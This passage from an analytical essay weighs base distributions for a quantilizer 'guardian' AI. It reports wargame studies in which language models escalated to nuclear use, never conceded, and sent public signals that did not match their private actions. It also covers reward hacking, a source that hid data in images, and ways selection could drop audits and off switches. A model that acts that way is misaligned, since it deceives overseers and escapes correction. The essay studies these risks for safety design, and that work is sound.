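When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the instructions, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. Longer simulated discussions led all three models to make more aggressive choices. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to people in aggression but further from them in the number of actions chosen. Designers would therefore have to choose a discussion length without knowing which one gives the right distribution. The discussions also had a "farcical harmony", in which players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed.

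In an earlier experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each govern a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Every day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tried five models and three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral scenario with no initial event.

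All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from the neutral start. They tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that their prompts probably affected the results. They had no human players for comparison, so they showed that models could start wars in a simulation, but not that models do so more often than people. The models in both experiments are now several generations old.

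### A nuclear crisis between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

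The models were very willing to use nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The accidents account for both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, although its own choices had already been extreme. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

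Eight of the 30 actions involved conceding something, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. This may be the most worrying result for a guardian. The most accommodating action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than capitulation in training, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

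Suppose a guardian has sealed off a city because of a laboratory warning, and the host country threatens war unless the guardian withdraws. Withdrawal might well be the best response. People sometimes back down in such cases, as Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba. If the guardian drew 1,000 answers from a model like these, they might not include a single withdrawal, and in that case a smaller q wouldn't help.

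GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios might explain some of the difference. But designers who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was, and a guardian would often be short of time.

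Claude's public signals were similarly misleading. While the stakes were low, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A human reviewer who came to trust such an agent over months of routine work would be relying on evidence that no longer applied when a crisis began.

These games have limits as evidence. Payne compared the models with history and with theories of strategy, not with people playing the same games. Every game produced a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless, and people in that setting might also have fought harder than real leaders would. War on the Rocks praises the design and Payne's caveats but objects to two popular readings of the results: that AI will necessarily make military crises more dangerous, and that models could replace human players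 in war games. The second objection is the relevant one here, because the designers of games with human players want to measure human judgement, and replacing the players removes it.

### What training as an assistant changes

The way developers train current models is a general reason to expect them to be poor substitutes for a human sample. Developers first train a model to predict text, which rewards it for matching the proportions in that text. If 30% of officials in the training text respond to a warning by evacuating the area, the best prediction is a 30% chance of evacuation. A model at this stage can imitate writers reasonably well, though writers aren't the same people as officials.

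Developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well. This training doesn't reward the model for choosing actions in the same proportions as people do. If raters slightly prefer a telephone call to an evacuation, the model scores highest by choosing the call every time.

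In practice, developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, which prevents a complete collapse. If D(a) is the original probability of answer a and r(a) is its score, the best the model can do is to make the new probability proportional to

D(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose officials are evenly split between telephoning the laboratory and closing it, and the call's score is higher by six times β. The odds of closing it fall by a factor of about 400, and a response that half of all officials would give appears about once in 400 answers. No fixed limit like Taylor's 1/q applies, because a larger difference in scores changes the odds by a larger factor.

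Assistant training could make a model safer than the officials. Raters would presumably dislike air strikes and secret prisons, so the trained model should choose these less often, and its k might be lower than that of any profession. But designers could no longer use a record of human conduct to support the claim that the model is safer. They would have to rely on raters, who see only the text of an answer and may give a high score to an evacuation order that sounds compassionate even if it would kill frail patients.

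Rewarding models for success on tasks takes them even further from a human sample. A model that has learned to find whatever passes a test already does some of the searching that quantilization is supposed to limit. Its ordinary answers may include strategies that few people would think of, and a quantilizer would treat these as part of the trusted distribution.

Designers could instead use a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training. Rivera and colleagues included one, GPT-4-Base, and reported its results separately because they expected it to be less precise and less safe. A base model's choices probably better match how often different actions appear in human writing, but much of the writing about a role like the guardian's is fiction.

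Designers can check either kind of model against a modest number of human teams for common responses, but not for the upper tail. To show with 95% confidence that people would choose some drastic measure less than once in 1,000 decisions, they would need about 3,000 teams, none of which chose it. That is three times as many answers as they wanted from the model.

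## Imagined ideal officials

Regulators, spies and soldiers would all bring harmful habits to the guardian's job, and telling a language model to play a wise official may hardly change what it does. Designers could instead work out for themselves what a well-informed, impartial and restrained official would do, and build the base distribution from that. Philosophers have used such imagined people since the eighteenth century to explain what makes an act right or a life good. They have also found several ways that imitating such a person goes wrong.

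### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth argued that to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to an online summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives or imagines them all, has no personal stake, isn't swayed by passion, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. If the observer also knew moral facts, Firth would be defining "right" in terms of someone who already knows what is right.

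Impartiality is an advantage in a guardian, but complete knowledge is dangerous to copy. Suppose one warning in ten about a laboratory is true, and the ideal official knows which warnings are true and storms the laboratory only after those. The guardian sees only the warning, so it can learn from her only that she storms after one warning in ten. If storming ranks highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 storms after every warning, and nine times out of ten the laboratory is innocent. If storming an innocent laboratory kills 100 bystanders, the guardian causes an average of 90 deaths per warning, while the official causes none. Designers would therefore have to imagine an official who knows only what the guardian knows and so sometimes makes honest mistakes.

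Peter Railton's version, from his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, starts with a real person, A. Railton imagines A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about himself and his circumstances, and calls this person A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual situation. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage.

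Railton meant this as an account of what is good for A, not of what A ought to do for other people. A corrupt minister's fully informed self might recommend a safer way to hide the money. To use Railton's account to describe an ideal public official, designers would have to add the impartiality that Firth's observer has by definition.

The philosopher Michael Smith distinguishes between doing what your ideal self would do, which treats that self as an exemplar, and doing what it would want you to do, which treats it as an adviser. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still prefers the adviser. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, retells his main example. A squash player has lost so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would shake the opponent's hand, but if the real player tried that,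 she would lose control and swing. A rational adviser who knew this would tell her to leave the court and calm down. Overton (1996), in a review of Smith's work, says it is better to ask what the calmer self would do if he were you than what you would do if you were him.

The fourth model was meant for AI from the start. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his "volition" is box B. In harder cases, the AI must predict how Fred would change as he learned. Yudkowsky describes three ways this prediction can go wrong: it can be too uncertain ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or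 end so far from the present Fred that he wouldn't understand it ("distance").

Spread gives probabilities for several things people might want, but Yudkowsky regards too much spread or muddle as a reason to stop. In his view, a young AI that runs into it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. A quantilizer that used spread as its base distribution would instead pick whichever possibilities scored best, despite the same uncertainty.

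The proposal also suits different designers than a quantilizer does. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the idea, presents it as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if you trust your ability to align it perfectly. People choose quantilizers because they lack that trust.

### An official who needs no auditor

The squash player illustrates what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978. It is the mistake of explaining what a person should do by what she would do under better conditions, when those conditions change what needs doing. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, gives an everyday example. Someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't look it up because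 she would already know.

Robert Johnson made a similar objection to virtue ethics in *Virtue and Right* (2003). On one popular theory, an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it. Johnson describes a habitual liar who is trying to reform and keeps a record of his lies to help him notice them. This seems an excellent thing for him to do, but a virtuous person would never do it because she has no lies to record.

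Many safeguards in public life resemble the liar's record. They exist because officials make mistakes and abuse power, so an official who did neither would have no use for them. An outside auditor, for example, would only slow her down.

Suppose real officials send 999 out of 1,000 emergency orders to an auditor before carrying them out. A guardian that copied them with q = 0.01 could skip the audit at most one time in ten, even if unaudited orders scored higher. Now suppose the ideal official sends only one order in 1,000. The guardian could then send at most one order in ten to the auditor, and it would probably send none, because an audit takes time and lowers the score. If one in 20 of the guardian's orders contains a serious mistake and an auditor catches nine mistakes in ten, serious mistakes get through in slightly less than 1% of orders when the guardian copies the real officials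 and in 5% when it copies the ideal one, so the guardian is about five times as dangerous when it copies the more admirable official.

Many precautions besides the audit would disappear, because an ideal official wouldn't need a second signature, a night's sleep before an irreversible decision, a written record of her reasons, or a switch that lets other people stop her. The danger comes from these missing precautions, so a designer who checked her actions for harmful ones might find none.

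Some of an ideal official's actions are also safe only because of what she would do next. She might take emergency powers during an outbreak and give them up the day it ended. If she would extend them by a month in one case out of 100, because the danger hadn't passed, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that decided separately each month could extend them every time. It would then have copied her decision to take the powers without ever giving them up.

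### Advice for a flawed machine

Smith's distinction handles the auditor case about as well as it handles the squash player's. Designers could ask how the ideal official would advise a powerful machine whose goals might be wrong and whose predictions might fail. She would presumably tell it to submit to an audit, keep records and leave the off switch alone.

The ideal-adviser approach works only if the adviser knows which of the machine's flaws to allow for. Under Tubert's rule for humans, the adviser can disregard a person's wish to take the number 5 bus if it rests on a wish to get to the beach and the bus goes somewhere else. If the person simply woke up wanting to be at the beach, that wish doesn't rest on any other, and the adviser has to accept it as part of the situation, along with the limits of what the person can do.

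A guardian's utility function is the closest thing it has to a wish of this basic kind. If that function omits wars, then by Tubert's rule the guardian's adviser would accept the omission and help it stop pathogens. Tubert is explaining what reasons an agent has, given what it cares about, so this is no objection to the rule. But designers want an adviser who treats the utility function as possibly mistaken and works around its mistakes. A perfectly informed adviser could do this, but the designers have to write her advice themselves, and they wanted a quantilizer because they couldn't find all the mistakes in the utility function.

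Some philosophers think Smith gave up on the exemplar too soon. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the exemplar can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. For the guardian, designers might try adding the machine's flaws to the exemplar's circumstances. They could imagine an ideal official who knows that her orders may arrive garbled and so wants somebody to check them. This seems to work for faults in the machinery around her, but it doesn't work for faults in her own reasoning because, as Tubert points out, you can't ask what a sound reasoner would do while reasoning badly.

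Advice also has to be usable. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the information a fully informed self could reliably convey to you limits what that self could reasonably want you to want. An ideal official might know that a certain informant lies about dates but not about places. If the guardian can't tell which informant it is dealing with, the best the official can offer is a cruder rule, such as waiting for a second source, and many people may die during the wait if an outbreak is spreading fast.

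Giving advice to a quantilizer raises a further difficulty. A good adviser would know that the machine ranks her suggestions and acts only on the top hundredth, so she would leave out anything dangerous to select and make sure that enough of the highest-scoring suggestions were harmless. If the designers ask for her advice properly, she would therefore be choosing a suitable base distribution for a guardian, which is the problem they started with.

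### Whether one mind can weigh every life

An impartial official has to weigh very different lives against each other. If she seals off a city, she may save strangers abroad from an infection while a shopkeeper inside loses his business and a daughter can't reach her dying father. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* summarizes David Sobel's 1994 objections to ideal advisers, which suggest that nobody could make such comparisons properly, however well informed.

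Sobel argues that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. The most promising solution is to have an adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering one life after living thousands of others may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. If an imagined official's judgement depends on which memories feel strongest at the end, designers who imagined the process differently would get different officials.

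Connie Rosati questions the adviser's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she claims that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A self who had absorbed every possible life might care about very different things, and then it isn't obvious why the original person should listen to that self. An official improved this much might have the same trouble with the public. People accept quarantine orders partly because they think the health minister cares about roughly what they care about.

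The forum post replies that a practical proposal can meet a lower standard than a philosophical theory. Railton needs his adviser to give the right answer in every case, because her answer defines what is good. An AI that uses an imagined adviser to estimate what people value needs only a good approximation. The post suggests a parliament, an idea it takes from Bostrom, in which many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. No member has to live more than one life, which avoids the problems of amnesia and madness but also means that none can compare all the lives. And if most of the possible versions are insane, a random selection could produce a parliament of mostly insane members.

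A guardian could benefit from the voting, but a quantilizer can't easily use it. If ten of the 1,000 members wanted to bomb the laboratory, they would lose a vote 990 to ten. But if designers instead used the 1,000 members' preferences as the base distribution, those ten could make up the top hundredth of the quantilizer's ranking, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then bomb the laboratory every time. Keeping the vote would prevent this, but it would leave only one answer, so the quantilizer would have nothing to choose from.

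Sobel's last objection is that an ideal adviser might think the ordinary person's life so far beneath her own that he would be better off dead. He compares this to the way people might judge their own lives after severe brain damage. A comment under the forum post, evidently by Yudkowsky, attributes this contempt to measuring losses against one's own position, a habit that a coherent set of values wouldn't include. If the gap were so great, the obvious advice would be to raise the ordinary person to the adviser's level. That answer is kinder, but it would alarm anyone who had appointed a guardian only to prevent catastrophes, because an official so far above other people might regard ordinary human life as a catastrophe.

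### Whether ideal people would agree

If all ideal officials made the same decisions, designers wouldn't have to worry much about which one they imagined. Smith once argued something close to this, that people's basic desires would converge as they reasoned better, and that perfect reasoners would all want the same things for their own sake.

Smith now considers that argument a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who each carefully consider the other's premises and find good grounds to reject them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome. Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who asks roughly what principles people could justify to each other. Careful reasoning from bad premises gives bad conclusions, so at least one of them may have started with bad premises. But Smith can't identify the better reasoner by checking who reached the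 moral truth, because he was using ideal reasoners to establish what the moral truth is. He still hopes to show that all reflective agents have the same obligations, using a different argument that starts from what it is to be an agent.

Until somebody settles this, designers have to choose which ideal official to imagine. If a laboratory had a one in 1,000 chance of a leak that would kill a million people, Shinger might bomb the building and kill 50 people, since this would save an expected 1,000 lives. Shcanlon might refuse, because the 50 could reasonably object, though both officials are informed, impartial and sincere. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, treats this kind of disagreement as a general problem for theories that define morality by a group of idealized advisers, and asks how to combine the advisers' rankings when they diverge.

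Yudkowsky's first answer was to act less where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, and to require more agreement for making something happen than for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. (Later in the same essay he treats these rules as optional parts of the design.)

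This caution is sensible for an AI that might otherwise remake the world, but it's less reassuring for a guardian, whose whole job is prevention. A rule that requires little agreement before the AI stops people from doing something would give the guardian wide freedom to use force, since closing laboratories, grounding aircraft and locking people indoors all count as prevention.

### When a good official does wrong

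The political philosopher Michael Walzer gives a reason to doubt that a good person in high office would always behave well. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he imagines a decent politician who comes to power during a colonial war. The politician's forces capture a rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the capital. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it anyway for the sake of the people in the buildings.

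Walzer thinks the politician who ordered torture may have done what his office required and still be guilty of a moral crime. A good politician feels that guilt and is willing to bear it. In his view, someone who refused ever to do wrong would be a bad choice for the office, though better than someone who did wrong without guilt. Utilitarians reply that if torture was the best available option, it wasn't wrong, and the guilt is at most a useful habit. The two views have much the same result for choosing a reference actor, because on both of them a good official sometimes orders something terrible.

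These orders are rare largely because the official is reluctant to give them, and selection can undo the effect of that reluctance. An ideal official might order torture after one warning in 1,000, and only when nothing else would work. A guardian with q = 0.01 that can't tell which warnings those are could then order it after one warning in ten, mostly when something gentler would have been enough. The guardian also feels no guilt and can't go to prison, so it copies the crime without the official's reasons to hesitate.

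Designers could decide that their official would never let innocent people die. That would lower the average harm, but it could also lower coverage, since such an official might have no response to some attacks. Designers might reasonably accept lower coverage, but they should then expect the guardian to fail against those attacks.

Officials such as prosecutors and soldiers often defend harsh acts by pointing to their role. Arthur Applbaum examines this defence in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), using the case of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who beheaded Louis XVI for the revolutionaries and later beheaded revolutionaries too. Sanson could claim that he was simply a good executioner. Applbaum argues that a role can't usually make an otherwise wrong act permissible. A lawyer who misleads a jury is still deceiving people, even if lawyers use a more respectable word for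 it.

The best opposing argument is that some roles belong to a larger system that corrects their excesses. A defence lawyer can argue one-sidedly because a prosecutor argues the opposite and a judge decides. The guardian has no opponent or judge, so one-sidedness can't be justified in the same way. Designers who imagine the ideal official as a model prosecutor or general may give the guardian a professional zeal that was acceptable only because someone else was there to resist it.

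### After ten years in office

Designers also have to decide at what point in the official's career to consult her. Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there is a different ideal version of her at each moment, and these versions may give conflicting advice. Choosing one moment seems arbitrary, and combining the versions requires a way to weigh their judgements against each other.

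Holding enormous power could change an official a great deal. At first she might ask for second opinions and apologize when a quarantine turned out to be unnecessary. After ten years of everyone obeying her, she might have stopped asking, and her advisers might have learned to tell her what she expected to hear. She might also believe that nobody else could do the job. Yudkowsky warns that humans have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good", and an office like this one would give her unusual freedom to act on it.

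This problem is easy to miss in Firth's list of traits. His ideal observer is dispassionate and impartial but otherwise normal, and a normal person might not stay dispassionate for long with the power to close any laboratory in the world. If designers stipulate that power never changes her, they are no longer describing a human being, and their knowledge of human beings becomes less useful for predicting what she would do.

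Designers could keep the official as she was on her first day and ask how she would react to every crisis. She would meet each one with a beginner's modesty and ignorance. Sealing off a city for the tenth time differs from doing it once, because people may have started hiding their sick relatives by then. She can't learn this if she never remembers the earlier times. If designers tell her about them, they need to predict how the knowledge would affect her, and that effect is part of how office changes people.

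The later official's approval of the person she has become doesn't settle the matter. In a comment under the forum post, Yudkowsky says that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want anyone to count that as a reason to give him the drug. Likewise, an official who has grown used to emergency powers will probably see good reasons to keep them.

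His original essay describes how an AI might see through such reasons. Fred says he wants to kill a man called Steve because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind, finds that he hates Steve and invented the justification, and predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified. So Fred's volition doesn't include the murder. The same method might separate an official's honest judgement from her attachment to power. But it requires detailed knowledge of her brain, and an imagined official has no brain to examine.

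### An official with no record

Taylor's bound is useful only if designers can estimate k, the average hidden harm from the reference actor's decisions. Accident reports, vaccination cards and death certificates give at least a rough idea of the harm real professions do. An imagined official has no such records, and even a very long list of decisions attributed to her would contain no evidence about their consequences, because nobody ever carried them out.

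If designers make k zero by definition, by imagining an official who never causes hidden harm, they can't say which actions she would take unless they already know which actions cause hidden harm. If they instead define her by her traits, as informed, impartial and restrained, they can make reasonable guesses about her actions but have no idea what her k is. Smith ran into much the same circularity when he tried to define ideal reasoners without assuming what they would conclude.

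Yudkowsky's comment has a good analogy for the first definition. A programmer building a chess program asks a philosophy student what the program should do. The student answers that it should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed moves that won't later turn out to be bad. This is true, but the programmer can't use it. Programmers made progress only because the rules of chess define winning, so a computer can search for moves that lead to a win. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a guardian did its job well.

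Designers could ask 1,000 thoughtful people what a wise official would do and treat the answers as data. The answers would form a real distribution, with an upper tail, but it would be a distribution of opinions about wisdom. Asking more people would measure those opinions more precisely without showing how much harm the actions would do. In March 2011, a panel asked about the nursing homes near Fukushima might well have agreed that a wise official would move the residents out at once. Every member could have missed the harm of moving them in a hurry, and the designers could not have detected the mistake from the answers.

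Imagined officials are also likely to be too sure of themselves. When people imagine a wise leader overruling a cautious ministry, they usually imagine that she was right. A real official who overrules a ministry is sometimes wrong, and knowing this makes her colleagues, and perhaps her, more careful next time. So a panel's answers may include more bold interventions than a sensible person would risk, and the quantilizer would favour the boldest because they look the most effective. Yudkowsky advises against acting on guesses about a friend's deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. A guardian modelled on somebody famous for knowing better would often break that rule.

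The designers' own errors are harder to catch. Yudkowsky complains that people who propose a few great moral principles for AI never seem to ask what happens if the principles are wrong, and he notes that slavery once seemed normal and harmless. Real officials who don't share a designer's mistaken belief will seldom act on it, which limits how often a quantilizer based on their actions can do so, even if the utility function rewards it. If the designers imagine the official as well as write the utility function, both contain the same mistake.

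Suppose the designers wrongly believe that the public would panic on hearing about a leaked pathogen, when most people would calmly stay indoors. Real health officials might hide one leak in 1,000, so a guardian that selected from their actions with q = 0.01 would hide at most one in ten. The designers' imagined official hides one in five, and their utility function ranks secrecy near the top, so a guardian that selects from that official's actions with the same q hides every leak. If each hidden leak leads to 500 deaths because people keep going to work and to the market, this guardian causes 500 deaths per leak, compared with an average of at most 50 for the guardian based on real officials. Imitating the imagined official exactly, without any selection, would still cause an average of 100.

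## Mixing sources, dividing the role and refusing to act

An imagined official has no record, and the record of every real profession includes serious harm. Designers might do better by combining sources, so that one makes up for another's faults. The table compares what each source would contribute to the guardian's job.

| Source | Typical action | Upper tail | Main imported harm | Quality of the data |
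|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and inspectors | Licences, inspections, warnings | Closures, groundings, evacuations | Deaths from hasty evacuation; reliance on a company's own evidence | Plentiful and mostly open, but some harms show up only in statistics |
| Intelligence agencies | Watching and assessing | Sabotage, coups, detention, killing | Violence and lost public trust | Secret, with an unknown bias |
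| Peacekeepers | Patrols, often no response to an attack | Sending in troops, rarely force | Disease and abuse that follow deployments | Public reports, but few cases of force |
| Smallpox campaign | Finding cases and vaccinating | Forced searches and vaccination | Sick people hiding from health workers | One campaign, described mostly by foreign experts |
| Players in exercises | Choosing from a scripted list | Depends on the script and on whom players blame | Choices made without real stakes | Closest to the job, but few players and no real outcomes |
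| Language models | Escalating, almost never conceding | Nuclear threats and strikes | Inability to back down | Unlimited, but not a human sample |
| Imagined ideal officials | Sound decisions without outside checks | Emergency powers, unaudited orders | Missing safeguards and the designers' own errors | None |

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine distributions, but apparently none for a role like a guardian's. We can only infer how well their methods would carry over.

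### Mixing professions

The simplest combination is a mixture. Suppose the base distribution is 90% regulators and 10% intelligence officers, because the designers hope the regulators' restraint will temper the officers. Suppose also that half of the officers' actions score higher than anything a regulator would do. Those actions make up 5% of the mixture, so a quantilizer with q = 0.05 chooses only from them and never acts like a regulator.

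With this mixture, the agent behaves exactly as it would using the officers' record alone with q = 0.5. At q = 0.01, the same mixture is equivalent to the officers' record alone with q = 0.1. Including the regulators makes the officers' worst actions less likely than using the officers' record alone at q = 0.01, but the designers could have got the same result by leaving the regulators out and raising q.

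To guarantee that at most a tenth of the agent's actions come from officers when q = 0.01, the designers would have to limit officers to 0.1% of the mixture. That might be worth doing, but the mixture would then be far less balanced than the word suggests.

Softer selection would help somewhat. The agent could make high-scoring actions moderately more likely instead of discarding everything below a cut-off. If it made the officers' top-scoring actions ten times as likely relative to everything else, they would account for about a third of its choices instead of all of them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a convenient way to control the strength of selection, by drawing a random number of candidates and adjusting only the average number. But in the robot experiments of *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*,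 no single degree of softness gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every kind of scoring error. A guardian's designers would have even less evidence for choosing a degree of softness.

### Keeping only what the sources agree on

Designers could instead treat the sources as the cautious imitator treats its hypotheses. The agent would take each action with the lowest probability that any source assigns to it, and refuse to act with the remaining probability. The table compares this rule with two others in a simple case with three possible actions.

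| | Inspect the laboratory | Close it | Sabotage it | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Intelligence officers | 0% | 40% | 60% | – |
| Average of the two | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0% |
| Lowest probability | 0% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that it can arise when developers train a language model to stay close to several others at once. If they penalize the KL divergence in one direction, the models' geometric mean becomes the reference, which allows only answers that every model might give. If they penalize it in the other direction, the average becomes the reference, which allows any answer that at least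 one model might give.

The rescaling makes the geometric mean risky. Suppose each profession would close the laboratory once in 1,000 warnings, and they have no other action in common. The geometric mean then closes it after every warning. The lowest-probability rule closes it once in 1,000 warnings and otherwise refuses to act.

The system's safety therefore depends largely on refusal. As with the cautious imitator, Taylor's bound holds for a quantilizer that draws from the result, provided it treats refusal as one of its options. The bound uses the smallest k among the sources, and the designers don't need to know which source has it. The bound doesn't count any harm caused by refusing.

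But the rule also limits coverage to that of the least capable source. Adding family doctors, who never close laboratories, would stop the guardian from closing them. If a laboratory is hidden, regulators write letters and intelligence officers photograph the site, so the two groups might agree on little except asking the host government about it.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a more flexible rule. The designers assume that some number of the sources are safe, say two out of three, without knowing which two. The system then works as follows:

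1. Pick a source at random and draw an action from it.
2. Look up the probability that each source gives to that action.
3. Divide the average of the two lowest probabilities by the average of all three, and accept the action with that probability.
4. After a rejection, try again, up to R times in total, and then refuse.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful result is at most R times the average chance for the two safest sources. They tested consensus sampling on three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would produce a doctored picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced none in 30 attempts, and its refusal rate fell from 37% when allowed one try to zero when allowed four. With so few attempts, the true rate of doctored pictures could still be as high as about 12%. The bad source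 was also easy to detect, because it gave its own pictures a probability of one and the other sources gave them very low probabilities.

Requiring agreement discards good ideas that only one source has. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". For a guardian, the loss could be serious. If Petrov was right that none of his colleagues would have dismissed the missile alert, requiring their agreement would have ruled out his decision.

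Agreement is also hard to reach on anything long. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. If a guardian has a 90% chance of finding agreement at each step, it completes a 100-step plan about once in 38,000 attempts. Agreement is much easier to reach on yes-or-no questions, such as whether to close a laboratory today, but whoever writes the questions can steer the guardian by choosing which ones to ask.

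### When every source makes the same mistake

Agreement among sources protects against faults they don't share. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested panels of four language models from different families. On a set of mathematics problems, the panel was unanimous on 85% and right on 99.5% of those. On two harder sets of academic questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time, because the models tended to make the same errors.

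On medical questions, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that agreement at the end of a discussion between models hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. How the agreement formed was more informative. When presented with evidence against their answer, the models abandoned a wrong consensus 14% to 26.5% of the time and a correct one 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. Designers could test a guardian's sources the same way, by giving each one a reason to doubt and seeing whether they still agree, although at least 73% of the wrong answers in the study survived this test.

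Professions can share mistakes too. In March 2011, regulators, soldiers and doctors might all have mistakenly favoured evacuating the nursing homes near Fukushima immediately. Imitation models could share even more mistakes, particularly if developers build them all from one language model.

### What refusing costs

Kalai and colleagues count refusal as safe by definition. That suits a chatbot, whose user only loses an answer, but people can die when a guardian refuses to act. Suppose one warning in ten is true, a true warning means a million deaths unless the guardian acts, and any action it takes would prevent them. An average of 100,000 people die per warning if the guardian always refuses, and 70,000 if it acts 30% of the time.

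The alternative is to keep trying until the sources agree on something. The limit on hidden harm is then the safest sources' average harm divided by the overlap. If that average is 1,000 deaths per decision, the comparison with refusing looks like this:

| Overlap between sources | Limit on hidden harm if the guardian never refuses | Cost of always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 3,300 deaths | 100,000 deaths |
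| 1% | 100,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths |

By this cautious standard, the guardian should act when its sources overlap a good deal and refuse when they hardly overlap at all. But they are likely to overlap least in unprecedented emergencies, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a guardian. The choice also depends on how often warnings are true. If only one in 1,000 is true, refusing leads to an average of 1,000 deaths per warning and is the safer choice even with a 30% overlap.

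*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a system designed never to refuse. The system makes a fixed number of attempts, and if they all fail, it picks one of the rejected candidates. The safety proof treats this last resort as negligibly rare, which is reasonable when the overlap is large. With an overlap of one in 1,000 and ten attempts, the system would pick a rejected candidate 99% of the time, and the proof gives no useful limit on the harm in those cases.

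Refusing does less harm when people can still act. If the guardian refuses today, health ministries and inspectors can deal with the warning as they would have without a guardian. After 20 years of relying on one, however, governments may have closed the offices that used to do this. The guardian would also need to refuse early enough to leave people time to respond.

Stopping halfway can be worse than either acting or refusing from the start. If a guardian seals off a city and its sources then disagree about how to deliver food, refusing to continue leaves the residents trapped. Designers would need to decide in advance how the guardian should hand over an unfinished operation, but the professions in the base distribution have rarely handed one over to people who weren't already involved.

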